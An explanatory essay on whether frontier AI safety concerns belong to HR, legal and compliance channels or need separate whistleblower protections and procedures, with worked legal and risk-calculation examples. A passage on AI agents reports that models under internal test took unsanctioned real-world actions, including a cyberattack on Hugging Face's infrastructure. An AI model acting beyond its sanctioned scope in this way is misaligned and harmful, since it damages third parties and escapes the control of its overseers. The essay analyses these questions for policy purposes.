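# Is AI safety an ordinary HR and legal risk or a separate kind of hazard?

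## The claim, and the company procedures it is set against

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divide their internal problems among specialist departments, as other large employers do. Human resources (HR) staff handle disputes between employees, lawyers handle possible lawsuits, compliance staff handle breaches of rules, and communications staff handle the press. Many AI researchers and some lawmakers think the gravest dangers of frontier AI don't belong to any of these departments, and they want separate reporting channels, decision-makers and laws for those dangers. Some of their critics think the danger is exaggerated. Others accept that it exists but think existing law and ordinary risk management can deal with it, or that a separate category would cause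 harm of its own.

### What each department does with a problem

An HR matter is a problem that a company handles as a question about one employee's conduct, performance or treatment. It usually begins with a complaint. In the standard procedure described in *Making Discrimination and Harassment Complaint Systems Better*, the employee files the complaint with HR, the employer promises an investigation, and discipline follows if the investigators find a violation of company policy.

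In *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large employers in the American Midwest, including a bank, a utility and two hospitals. Nine of the ten said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having an internal procedure, and they also worried about bad publicity. All ten called the procedure good management, and several mentioned morale and productivity. Six usually finished a case within two weeks. Handlers closed a case when they had found a resolution that satisfied the people involved, and they seldom declared what did or did not count as discrimination. Several said, however, that company policy obliged them to investigate reports of illegal or unsafe conditions whatever the complainant wanted. Edelman and her co-authors point out that the employer was in effect both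 the judge and a possible opponent in court. The study is more than thirty years old and its sample was small, and because the handlers were describing their own work, their account probably flatters them.

HR procedure therefore protects the employer, and it protects employees to the extent that keeping them satisfied benefits the employer. People outside the company have no part in it. The outcome is also usually confidential. Frank Dobbin of Harvard University notes that grievance procedures carry confidentiality clauses. When OpenAI defended three dismissals in October 2026, it said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

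Lawyers instead assess legal risk, which is the chance of a lawsuit, a fine or a prosecution against the company, and they measure it by what that would cost the company. An in-house lawyer's client is the company, so harm to outsiders counts to the extent that the outsiders, or a government, could make the company pay for it. The lawyer can close the file when the parties settle, a court dismisses the claim, the time for suing runs out, or the remaining exposure looks small enough to accept. Compliance staff compare what the company does with statutes, regulators' orders and the company's own policies, so they have nothing to compare a danger with if no rule describes it. They finish when they have found no breach or corrected the one they found.

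Reputational risk is the chance that a company loses trust, customers or staff because of how people see it. Communications staff manage it, mostly by preparing for a story before it breaks and responding to it afterwards, and they consider a problem over when attention moves elsewhere.

Enterprise risk management is the company-wide process that sits above all of these. It involves listing risks of every kind, ranking them and giving each an owner. The international standard ISO 31000 is a common template. Risks rarely come off the list. The owner reduces a risk to a level that management accepts and reviews it from time to time. In principle the list can include any risk, even mass casualties, so people who oppose a separate category for AI often begin their argument with it. AI specialists seem to have known rather little about enterprise risk management a few years ago. *Towards best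 practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that AI companies might adopt. When asked about enterprise risk management, 25.5% answered "I don't know", the highest share for any item, and 56.9% agreed with it. By comparison, 98% agreed with assessing a model's risks before its release, and nobody answered "I don't know".

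Frontier AI companies send some safety concerns through their HR and legal departments. In a post on its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) lists AI safety among the subjects employees have a right to raise. Concerns usually go to the employee's manager, HR, Compliance or Legal, but employees can also use an anonymous phone and web line. Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security handle reports of possible legal or policy violations, and certain issues may reach the board's Audit Committee. OpenAI does not specify in the post who would decide about a danger that violates no law or policy.

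### One memo, four readers

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI company learns that a new model is running as an agent (it carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) on test machines connected to the internet. The monitoring software records one action in twenty, and nobody reads the records on weekends. On a Thursday evening she writes a two-page memo that calls the decision to go ahead "reckless", names the head of testing who made it, and asks for a halt until the software records every action. She then posts the memo in an internal channel with two hundred readers. No statute or company policy sets a minimum level of monitoring for internal tests.

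The head of testing complains to HR, so the HR officer has a dispute between two people to settle. She needs to know whether "reckless" was an attack on a colleague, whether the posting broke the rules of conduct, and whether anyone has since punished the engineer for speaking up, which would be retaliation. She interviews both, finds them angry and short of sleep, and brokers an agreement that the engineer will take such worries to her manager first and the head of testing will answer them within two days. The case closes after nine working days, but the software still records one action in twenty. *Internal Dispute Resolution*, the published version of the Midwestern study, reports that something similar happened to discrimination complaints, which complaint handlers tended to recast "as typical managerial problems". None of this makes the HR officer incompetent, because her procedure was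 the one most likely to reveal bullying if the head of testing had been bullying the engineer.

The company's lawyer reads a dated memo in which an engineer warned of a specific defect. If the model later damages somebody's systems, the injured party's lawyers can demand the memo, and a court may take it as proof that the company knew. He tells everyone to keep their copies, since destroying evidence would make matters worse. He also asks the engineer to write about the subject only to him, hoping that later exchanges will be covered by legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications between a lawyer and a client from courts and regulators. Then he works out who could sue, under which law and for how much. He may well recommend stopping the test, because the memo has made it more expensive to continue. He may just as well conclude that nobody has suffered any damage, so there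 is no claim and he can close the file.

The communications director worries that two hundred people can read the memo. She finds out who has opened it, asks for fewer people to have access, and drafts a statement in case a journalist calls. If no one calls within a month, she stops thinking about it. If someone does, the fastest honest answer might be that the company has fixed the monitoring, so she too can end up pushing for the repair.

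The safety officer begins by checking whether the memo is true and is not concerned with the engineer's tone. He asks what the model can reach from the test machines, who outside the company could be harmed, and what the model did during the hours without records. That evening he cuts the internet connection, has the software changed to record every action, and sends two people to reconstruct the missing hours from the network traffic. If they finish and find nothing, he closes the matter. Otherwise he opens a much larger investigation.

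Suppose she had misread a screen and the software was recording everything all along. The safety officer could then close the matter in an hour, but nobody else could close it just because the memo was false. The lawyer would still have an awkward document, the communications director a possible leak, and the HR officer two people who are not speaking to each other.

The example is tidier than a real company, where colleagues talk and a sensible HR officer would forward the memo to the safety officer on the first morning. A company could also enter "incomplete monitoring of internal tests" in its enterprise risk management list and make the head of testing its owner. That would at least keep the problem on record, but the person responsible for it would be the one the engineer was criticizing. How often staff forward such memos, and what happens to the content along the way, are empirical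 questions. They matter because people tend to report internally first. *Publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal to AI companies on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites figures from the American securities regulator showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had first tried to settle the matter within their organizations. Those whistleblowers' reports turned out to be valuable, so the figure may not hold for everyone with a concern.

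### Three claims that people run together

People who say that AI safety "is not an HR issue" may mean any of these:

1. The claim about kind: the hazard of frontier AI differs in kind from the hazards that companies already manage.

2. The claim about handling: HR, legal, compliance and communications procedures handle this hazard badly.

3. The claim about separate procedures: the hazard needs reporting channels, decision-makers and laws of its own.

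The other two claims do not depend on the claim about kind. A critic who shows that AI resembles older technologies has therefore not refuted them, and an advocate can defend them without insisting that nothing like AI has ever existed.

A problem may be handled poorly inside companies, and be given its own procedures in law, without being a separate kind of hazard. Job discrimination is an ordinary workplace problem, yet Edelman and her co-authors concluded that internal handling tends to undermine the rights that civil rights law declares, because it solves the individual's problem and leaves the general question unaddressed. Congress had already given discrimination its own statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, with administrative and legal channels outside the company that an employer cannot forbid its employees to use. Similarly, many chemical companies keep process safety,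 the prevention of rare major accidents, apart from everyday injuries to workers, even though an explosion is not a new kind of event.

There are other ways one of these claims could be true while another is false. The handling could be bad, but if it could be fixed by repairing the existing procedure, such as by requiring HR staff to pass every technical allegation to an engineer within a day, the claim about separate procedures would be unsupported. A hazard might also differ in kind and still fit an existing procedure with small changes, or be so strange that no procedure helps.

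Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Testing whether AI safety is a separate kind of hazard requires evidence on how frontier AI systems cause harm and how large the harm could be. Testing the claim about how companies handle warnings requires records of what they did with actual ones. Testing the claim about separate procedures requires comparing companies or industries that set up special channels with those that improved their ordinary ones, and this evidence is the hardest to find.

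### The argument in numbered form

The case for separate treatment appears in open letters, policy papers and resignation statements, seldom in one place and seldom in order. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Some dangers of frontier AI break no law.

2. The harm may be too large or too rare for a company's own risk calculation to count it properly.

3. HR and legal procedures distort safety information, by delaying it, narrowing it or hiding it.

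4. AI agents can cause harm that no person intended.

Conclusion: frontier AI needs reporting channels, decision-makers and laws that are separate from those for HR matters, legal risk and reputational risk.

If the engineer's memo describes a danger that breaks no law, compliance staff have no breach to find, and she may have no legal protection for having written it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written by current and former AI company employees, made this point in June 2024. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), written by legal scholars, went a little further and urged California to protect employees who disclose risks to public safety even when no company policy is violated.

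The premise about size and rarity concerns who decides, because a company weighs what it stands to lose, which can be far less than what other people stand to lose. The premise about distortion concerns whether a decision-maker, inside or outside the company, learns of the danger in time and in a usable form. The two premises are independent. A chief executive with perfect information could still take a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Distortion could also mislead a chief executive with excellent motives, for example if three departments summarize a warning until it reads like a resolved interpersonal conflict.

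The premise about agents is the newest, and it comes closest to the claim that AI safety is a separate kind of hazard. HR investigators look for a person who did something wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. An investigator may find that no employee ordered the attack. An employee may still have been careless, which is one reason people dispute how new the problem is.

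The argument does not need the claim that AI safety is a separate kind of hazard, so refuting that claim would not defeat it. Without the premise about agents, the other three remain, and they could apply to a chemical plant or a bank. But even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only with a fifth, that separate procedures would work better than repaired ordinary ones, by enough to justify the added burden. Advocates tend to leave this premise unstated, and much of the serious opposition is aimed at it.

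### Who holds the claim and who rejects it

Few people have taken a public position on all three claims, so the list below shows which claims each person has addressed.

Those who hold some part of it:

- Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives", as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts.
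- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Irish Times.
- The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that AI is "not a normal technology, and OpenAI is not a normal company", a plain statement of the claim about kind, which appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.
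- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly pushed for government regulation and now wants a global slowdown, as Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports.
- Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* recommends to Congress, and so supports separate law whatever he thinks about kind.
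- Representative Ro Khanna wants Congress to create an AI regulatory agency, The Irish Times reports.

Those who reject some part of it:

- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in a widely read essay of 2023 that fears of existential risk are overblown.
- Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the best-known people warning about AI, has dismissed their warnings for years, as Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.
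- Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown and urges light regulation.
- David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, belongs to a group that Africanews describes as fundamentally opposed to regulation.
- Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, says that safety-driven regulation threatens small companies that cannot absorb its costs.

The people on the two lists are not quite arguing about the same question. Andreessen and LeCun deny that the danger is as large as the others say, while Tan objects to the burden of separate rules. None of the five, in the statements cited here, defends the way an HR department would treat the engineer's memo. On the other side, a researcher's estimate that AI may kill everyone describes the hazard, but not whether a new reporting channel would lower the odds. The number of supporters helps only a little.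 Fortune reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter of concern in July 2026. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Jasmine Wang, a signatory and later one of the three whom OpenAI dismissed, who guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at such companies. She described the letter as asking the US government to pace AI development, which a person could support without having a view on who should read the memo.

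## Why whistleblower law misses dangers that break no law

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people at will, which means without giving a reason, unless their actual reason is one the law forbids. An employee who reports a danger is therefore safe only if her report is a protected disclosure, which the law forbids her employer to punish. The statutes that matter most to AI employees protect reports of illegal acts, but some dangers of frontier AI break no law (the first premise), so employees who report those dangers may not be protected.

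Thirteen people made this argument on June 4, 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By TIME's count, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at either company. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Senior AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

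The signatories reasoned that AI companies know things about their models' abilities and the weakness of their safeguards that nobody outside knows, and that the companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to tell governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from telling anyone except the company itself, and ordinary whistleblower protections don't help because they "focus on illegal activity". The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

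1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no withholding of vested benefits (pay or shares a person has already earned) as punishment for it.

2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.

3. A culture of open criticism in which staff may also take concerns to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.

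4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last of these is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. All four are promises for companies to make, and the letter contains no draft statute. It also describes no case of a company punishing an employee for reporting a lawful danger, although the signatories mention a history of retaliation in the industry. The best-documented dispute behind the letter took place at OpenAI a few weeks earlier and was about contracts.

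### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses, which barred them from revealing certain facts or criticizing the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on May 17, 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024) that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, dates the practice to about 2017. People who had signed could not mention the terms, so outsiders learned of them only when somebody refused to sign.

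Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024, and on May 11 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had not signed OpenAI's exit agreement. The equity he expected to lose, which news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticize the company, though he still owed it the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

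Piper later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of the Vox article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the clause and said he had not known about it, in a post that appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox days later suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and promised to release former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have said that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Most people would have little reason to announce their release, so the difference doesn't show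 that OpenAI broke its promise. Anthropic also began removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements that summer.

In July, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They asked it to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) presented the agreements as a barrier to reporting concerns about AI safety. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal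 authorities, and whether the company had let them (Grassley, 2024). Nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action on the complaint.

The SEC has rules against gagging employees but no authority over how a company tests a model. People worried about AI safety therefore complained to the SEC about agreements that restricted what employees could say. Press coverage protected Kokotajlo's equity, and no court ruled on the agreement. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) thought that a company might well lose if it tried to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still silence people.

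### What an employee must show

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, counted some 60 federal statutes on separate subjects, from meat safety to tax evasion. An employee at an AI company would probably look at three laws: section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron accounting scandal, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis.

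Bullock and Arnold consider the California statute the most important existing protection at frontier AI companies. Under the text on FindLaw, an employee must show that:

1. she disclosed information, or her employer believed that she had or might;

2. she gave it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem;

3. she had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a violation of a statute, rule or regulation;

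4. the employer retaliated against her because of it.

An employee doesn't have to be right that the law was broken, as long as her belief was reasonable. An employer that loses may owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, and the court can order it to pay her legal fees. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide from an employment law firm, adds that the burden of proof favors the employee.

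The engineer's memo meets most of these requirements. She disclosed information, and the two hundred readers of the channel presumably included her manager. If the company dismissed her over the memo, she could easily prove the connection. But her claim fails because the incomplete monitoring broke no statute or regulation, and she knew that. The statute would have protected her if she had wrongly but reasonably believed that some regulation required full recording.

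Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies with publicly traded securities and to subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, according to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. It covers Google DeepMind because its parent, Alphabet, is listed. OpenAI was privately held when the open letter appeared. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. She can report it to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor, and if the company punishes her she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The engineer's claim would fail at a listed company because gaps in a test log are not fraud,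 and at a private company it would fail immediately because the Act would not apply.

Dodd-Frank applies to any employer, listed or not, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws (text on GovInfo). The Supreme Court enforced that definition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, so the statute does not cover a person who reports only inside the company (Vanatko, 2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*). Those who qualify can recover double back pay. If their information leads to sanctions above $1 million, they can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The engineer told her colleagues instead of the SEC, and sending the SEC a copy of her memo would not help, because it has nothing to do with securities.

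Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical in which a company's internal evaluation finds that users could get a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure. In a hurry to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misstates the test results. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits after a disaster, but until then it is uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. So an employee who had told a government agency in confidence might have no remedy if the company fired her.

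In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the danger of the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime, so after the attack lawyers could at least argue about who had committed one, but an employee giving a warning beforehand would have had only a prediction to report.

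### Objections about the size of the gap

An AI engineer in California who reports a privacy breach or a fraud has the same legal protection as a worker in any other industry. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments for the Institute for Law & AI on the report of that name, pointed out that the report had omitted section 1102.5. They wrote that because this section covers every statute and regulation, a new law protecting AI employees who report violations would probably be redundant unless it added something, such as protection for reports of danger.

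Kohn goes further. About 45 states, including California, have a public policy exception to at-will employment, and he told TechTarget that it should protect an AI developer who has a valid concern about catastrophic harm, even without proof of a violation. He may be right, but he argues for whistleblowers professionally, and the article cites no decision that applied the exception to an AI danger. An employee deciding whether to risk her job therefore can't rely much on his theory. California's courts have also generally expected the policy to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation, so she may still have to tie the danger to existing law, even if she doesn't have to show that anyone broke it.

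Fraud law offers a more promising route. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget that the law may protect an employee who reports that her company lied to investors about the risks of its AI, even though it would not protect her for reporting the danger alone. Suppose the engineer's employer had assured investors that it recorded every action its agents took during tests. Her memo would then be evidence of a false statement. If she took it to the SEC, Dodd-Frank might protect her even at a private company, since the rules against securities fraud also apply to private companies that sell shares. Frontier AI companies publish a great deal about safety and raise money often, so this could matter in many real disputes. It matters more at listed companies, because they must issue regular reports, any of which could mislead investors about safety.

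This protection still doesn't cover employees of a company that told investors nothing, or told them only that it takes appropriate precautions. Such a company has not lied, so its employees have no fraud to report. The protection also gives companies a reason to be vague. Bullock and Arnold raised a similar objection to tying protection to breaches of company policy, which would let a company reduce its exposure by adopting weaker policies.

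Lawmakers could instead enact safety duties. If California required developers to record every action of an agent under test, the same memo would report a violation, and section 1102.5 would protect the engineer without a new whistleblower law. Elsewhere, protection would depend on state law, because Congress doesn't always attach whistleblower protection to the duties it creates. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, gave TechTarget the example of a 2022 federal act that requires companies to report certain cyber incidents but has no whistleblower section.

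### Whether the gap is only a delay

Some legislatures have protected reports of lawful dangers. Federal employees are protected if they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions in good faith. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of violations, but Illinois is another. Bullock and Arnold quote an Illinois statute that covers good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. An engineer in Chicago might therefore have a claim over a memo that would give her no claim under California's section 1102.5. Fifteen months after the open letter, California enacted SB 53, an AI statute that protects some reports of catastrophic risk. In August 2026, Congress was still considering a broader bill from Grassley.

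On this evidence, each gap in the law comes from delay, but the delays recur. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. Successors with slightly different technology appeared before courts had settled whether Napster was legal. Lower courts found some of these successors lawful, and the Supreme Court didn't reverse those decisions until 2005. AI companies replace their best models far faster than that. Legislators can write a duty only for a danger they know about, and the first people to know are often employees whose reports the law doesn't yet protect. As long as protection depends on a violation, some dangers will always fall outside it, even if the law has since covered earlier ones.

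A law that protects reports of danger would end this cycle, but it doesn't have to be specific to AI. California could add the federal employees' wording to section 1102.5, which would also protect workers in refineries and hospitals. The premise therefore supports changing whistleblower law more strongly than it supports a separate category for AI. An AI statute might be easier to pass, or might name an official with the expertise to read the reports. Bullock and Arnold think having such a recipient may matter even more than protection from retaliation. They suggested a secure government hotline or office, because a well-protected worker's warning might otherwise reach nobody able to act on it.

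### Disagreements over lawful decisions

The opposite worry is that such a law would protect too much. Almost any release will seem premature to somebody at an AI company. If the law protects reports of lawful conduct, an employee who objects to a release and is overruled could call her objection a safety disclosure and sue over her next poor performance review. Managers might then hesitate to overrule or dismiss anyone who had once written a memo raising concerns. Bullock and Arnold add that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand trade secrets to competitors.

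A "reasonable belief" test removes many of these cases. A federal employee meets it only if a disinterested observer who knew the facts that the employee knew, or could easily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The danger must also be substantial and specific. The engineer's memo describes particular machines and gaps in the monitoring, so an observer could check each point. Whether the danger was substantial would depend on what the model could do from those machines. She could keep her protection even if she had misread her screen, provided the mistake was understandable. A colleague who wrote only that the company was "moving too fast" would not be protected, because an observer could not tell what harm he expected or to whom. Federal law also excludes disagreements over lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision reveals a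 listed wrong or danger.

Even a successful claim would not give the engineer control over the test. The company could read her memo, disagree with it and carry on, so long as it did not punish her for writing it. Bullock and Arnold consider this the main reason Grassley's bill would burden companies so little. A company might still have to pay lawyers to defeat a weak claim, and the two do not estimate how often that would happen.

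The test also excludes some of what the open letter was about. Bullock and Arnold concede that the bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm, or disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, which the signatories wanted companies to tolerate when other processes had failed. The signatories listed human extinction through loss of control among the possible risks, but an employee would struggle to call that danger specific until she could point to a particular model and failed safeguard. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may report it. That helps more with moderate dangers that are easy to demonstrate, such as the engineer's, than with severe ones whose likelihood experts dispute. Railroad engineers can be expected to give similar answers about whether a worn brake is dangerous, but AI researchers'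 estimates of the same risk differ so much that either side could find a respected expert to support its view of whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

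## Harm too large or too rare for a company's own risk calculation

Even if executives believe a warning about a lawful danger, they still have to decide whether to pay to remove it. Companies usually compare that cost with what they themselves stand to lose. The second premise in the case for separate treatment is that this comparison fails when the harm is very large or very rare. A company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could ever pay, and if it has no record of disasters, it may underestimate even its own losses.

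Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it described many of the possible accidents by their effect on Anthropic. For example, it warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about risks to their investment, so the prospectus is weak evidence of how Anthropic's executives make decisions, but it fairly shows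 how a financial risk calculation treats harm to outsiders.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full damage it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who owns $30,000 and might cause a $100,000 accident. He will treat it as a $30,000 accident, since he can't lose more than he has. Shavell also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million. Because it can't lose more than that, it may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and may then spend too little on running the plant safely.

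Let p be the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society's expected loss is p × H, while the company's is p times the smaller of H and A. A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution if it costs less than it saves the company in expected losses. The figures below are invented and assume the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets.

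| | Larger harm | Smaller harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, p | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm, H | $10 trillion | $50 billion |
| Company's assets, A | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Society's expected loss per year | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Company's expected loss per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| What society saves if p is halved | $5 billion | $25 million |
| What the company saves if p is halved | $0.5 billion | $25 million |
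| Yearly cost of the precaution that halves p | $3 billion | $10 million |
| Company's decision | Refuses | Buys |

Society would gain $2 billion a year from the $3 billion precaution, but the company would lose $2.5 billion a year by paying for it. With the smaller harm, the precaution saves the company as much as it saves society, so the company buys it without any special law. Harm is therefore too large for a company's own risk calculation only when it exceeds what the company is worth.

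The limit also affects whether a company offers a product at all. If the model in the first column earned its developer $4 billion a year, the developer would sell it, because its own expected loss is only $1 billion, even though the expected harm to everyone is $10 billion.

These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court regards the precaution as proper care, a company that takes it escapes liability and saves the whole $1 billion, compared with $0.5 billion under strict liability. It would then buy a precaution costing $0.8 billion, which it would refuse under strict liability, but would still refuse the one costing $3 billion.

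### What an AI company is worth

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, and it ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* puts the valuation at the offering price at about $1.1 trillion without stock options and similar claims. By either measure, the company was worth far more than the losses from a cyberattack that cost its victims $50 billion. Only something like a pandemic, a war or a long failure of essential infrastructure would clearly cause more harm than the company could cover with its entire value.

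Most of the market value, however, comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and they would expect much less after a catastrophe. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Victims might therefore receive far less than $1.5 trillion in total, and they would be competing for it with the company's other creditors. The owners have a stronger incentive to be careful than this limit on compensation suggests, because they could lose the entire value of their shares in an accident that caused only $200 billion of damage. A company might also take more care to prevent smaller accidents than the table implies, because losing customers could cost it more than the damages.

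Even when a company could afford to pay for the harm, it has less incentive to prevent it because a victim may be unable to prove who caused it or that anyone was negligent. If the company in the second column expected to pay in only one accident out of ten, halving p would save it $2.5 million a year, and it would refuse the $10 million precaution. It would also refuse if it were worth $5 billion instead of $1 trillion. This complicates Garry Tan's complaint that safety rules burden small companies, because a small company with a dangerous model has the least to lose.

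A wealthy company can still make bad decisions. BP was worth well over $100 billion before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost it around $65 billion, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident. Executives also have motives other than money. One who thinks a model could kill everyone presumably wants to live, whatever a court might do to his company, but he may also think that a less careful competitor will build the model if he doesn't.

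### Four years is a short record

Even a company that could pay for any harm would struggle to estimate the chance of a rare one. ChatGPT has been public for about four years, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe in that time. If the yearly chance is constant and the years are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance after n years without a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For four years, this is about 53%. If the chance were that high, four years without a catastrophe would still happen about one time in twenty. Ruling out a yearly chance above 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

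Counting each company separately helps somewhat. Five companies with four years each without such a harm provide twenty company-years, which rule out chances above about 14% per company per year. But the companies train similar models on similar data, so their records are not fully independent. Models in 2022 were also much less capable than today's, so their safety record is weak evidence about the models companies are testing now.

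A company that ranks its risks by past claims will therefore put catastrophe at the bottom. A hypothetical company might face 40 employment claims a year at an average of $200,000, or $8 million in total, and no catastrophe claims. Yet the company in the first column of the table has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, even excluding the harm it could never pay for. A company that relies on this ranking would misjudge its own interests as well as society's.

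Real claims have the same bias. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurance broker Gallagher counted AI-related lawsuits up to 2025 and found that 11.9% were patent claims and 11.2% were copyright claims. A risk manager who relied on that count would give priority to patent disputes.

Past claims are a poor guide to rare events, so good risk managers also study near misses and imagined scenarios. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modeled on the one for aviation. Data on near misses would help with dangers that usually show up first in small accidents, but much less with a danger that appears only once models are capable enough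 to cause a large accident.

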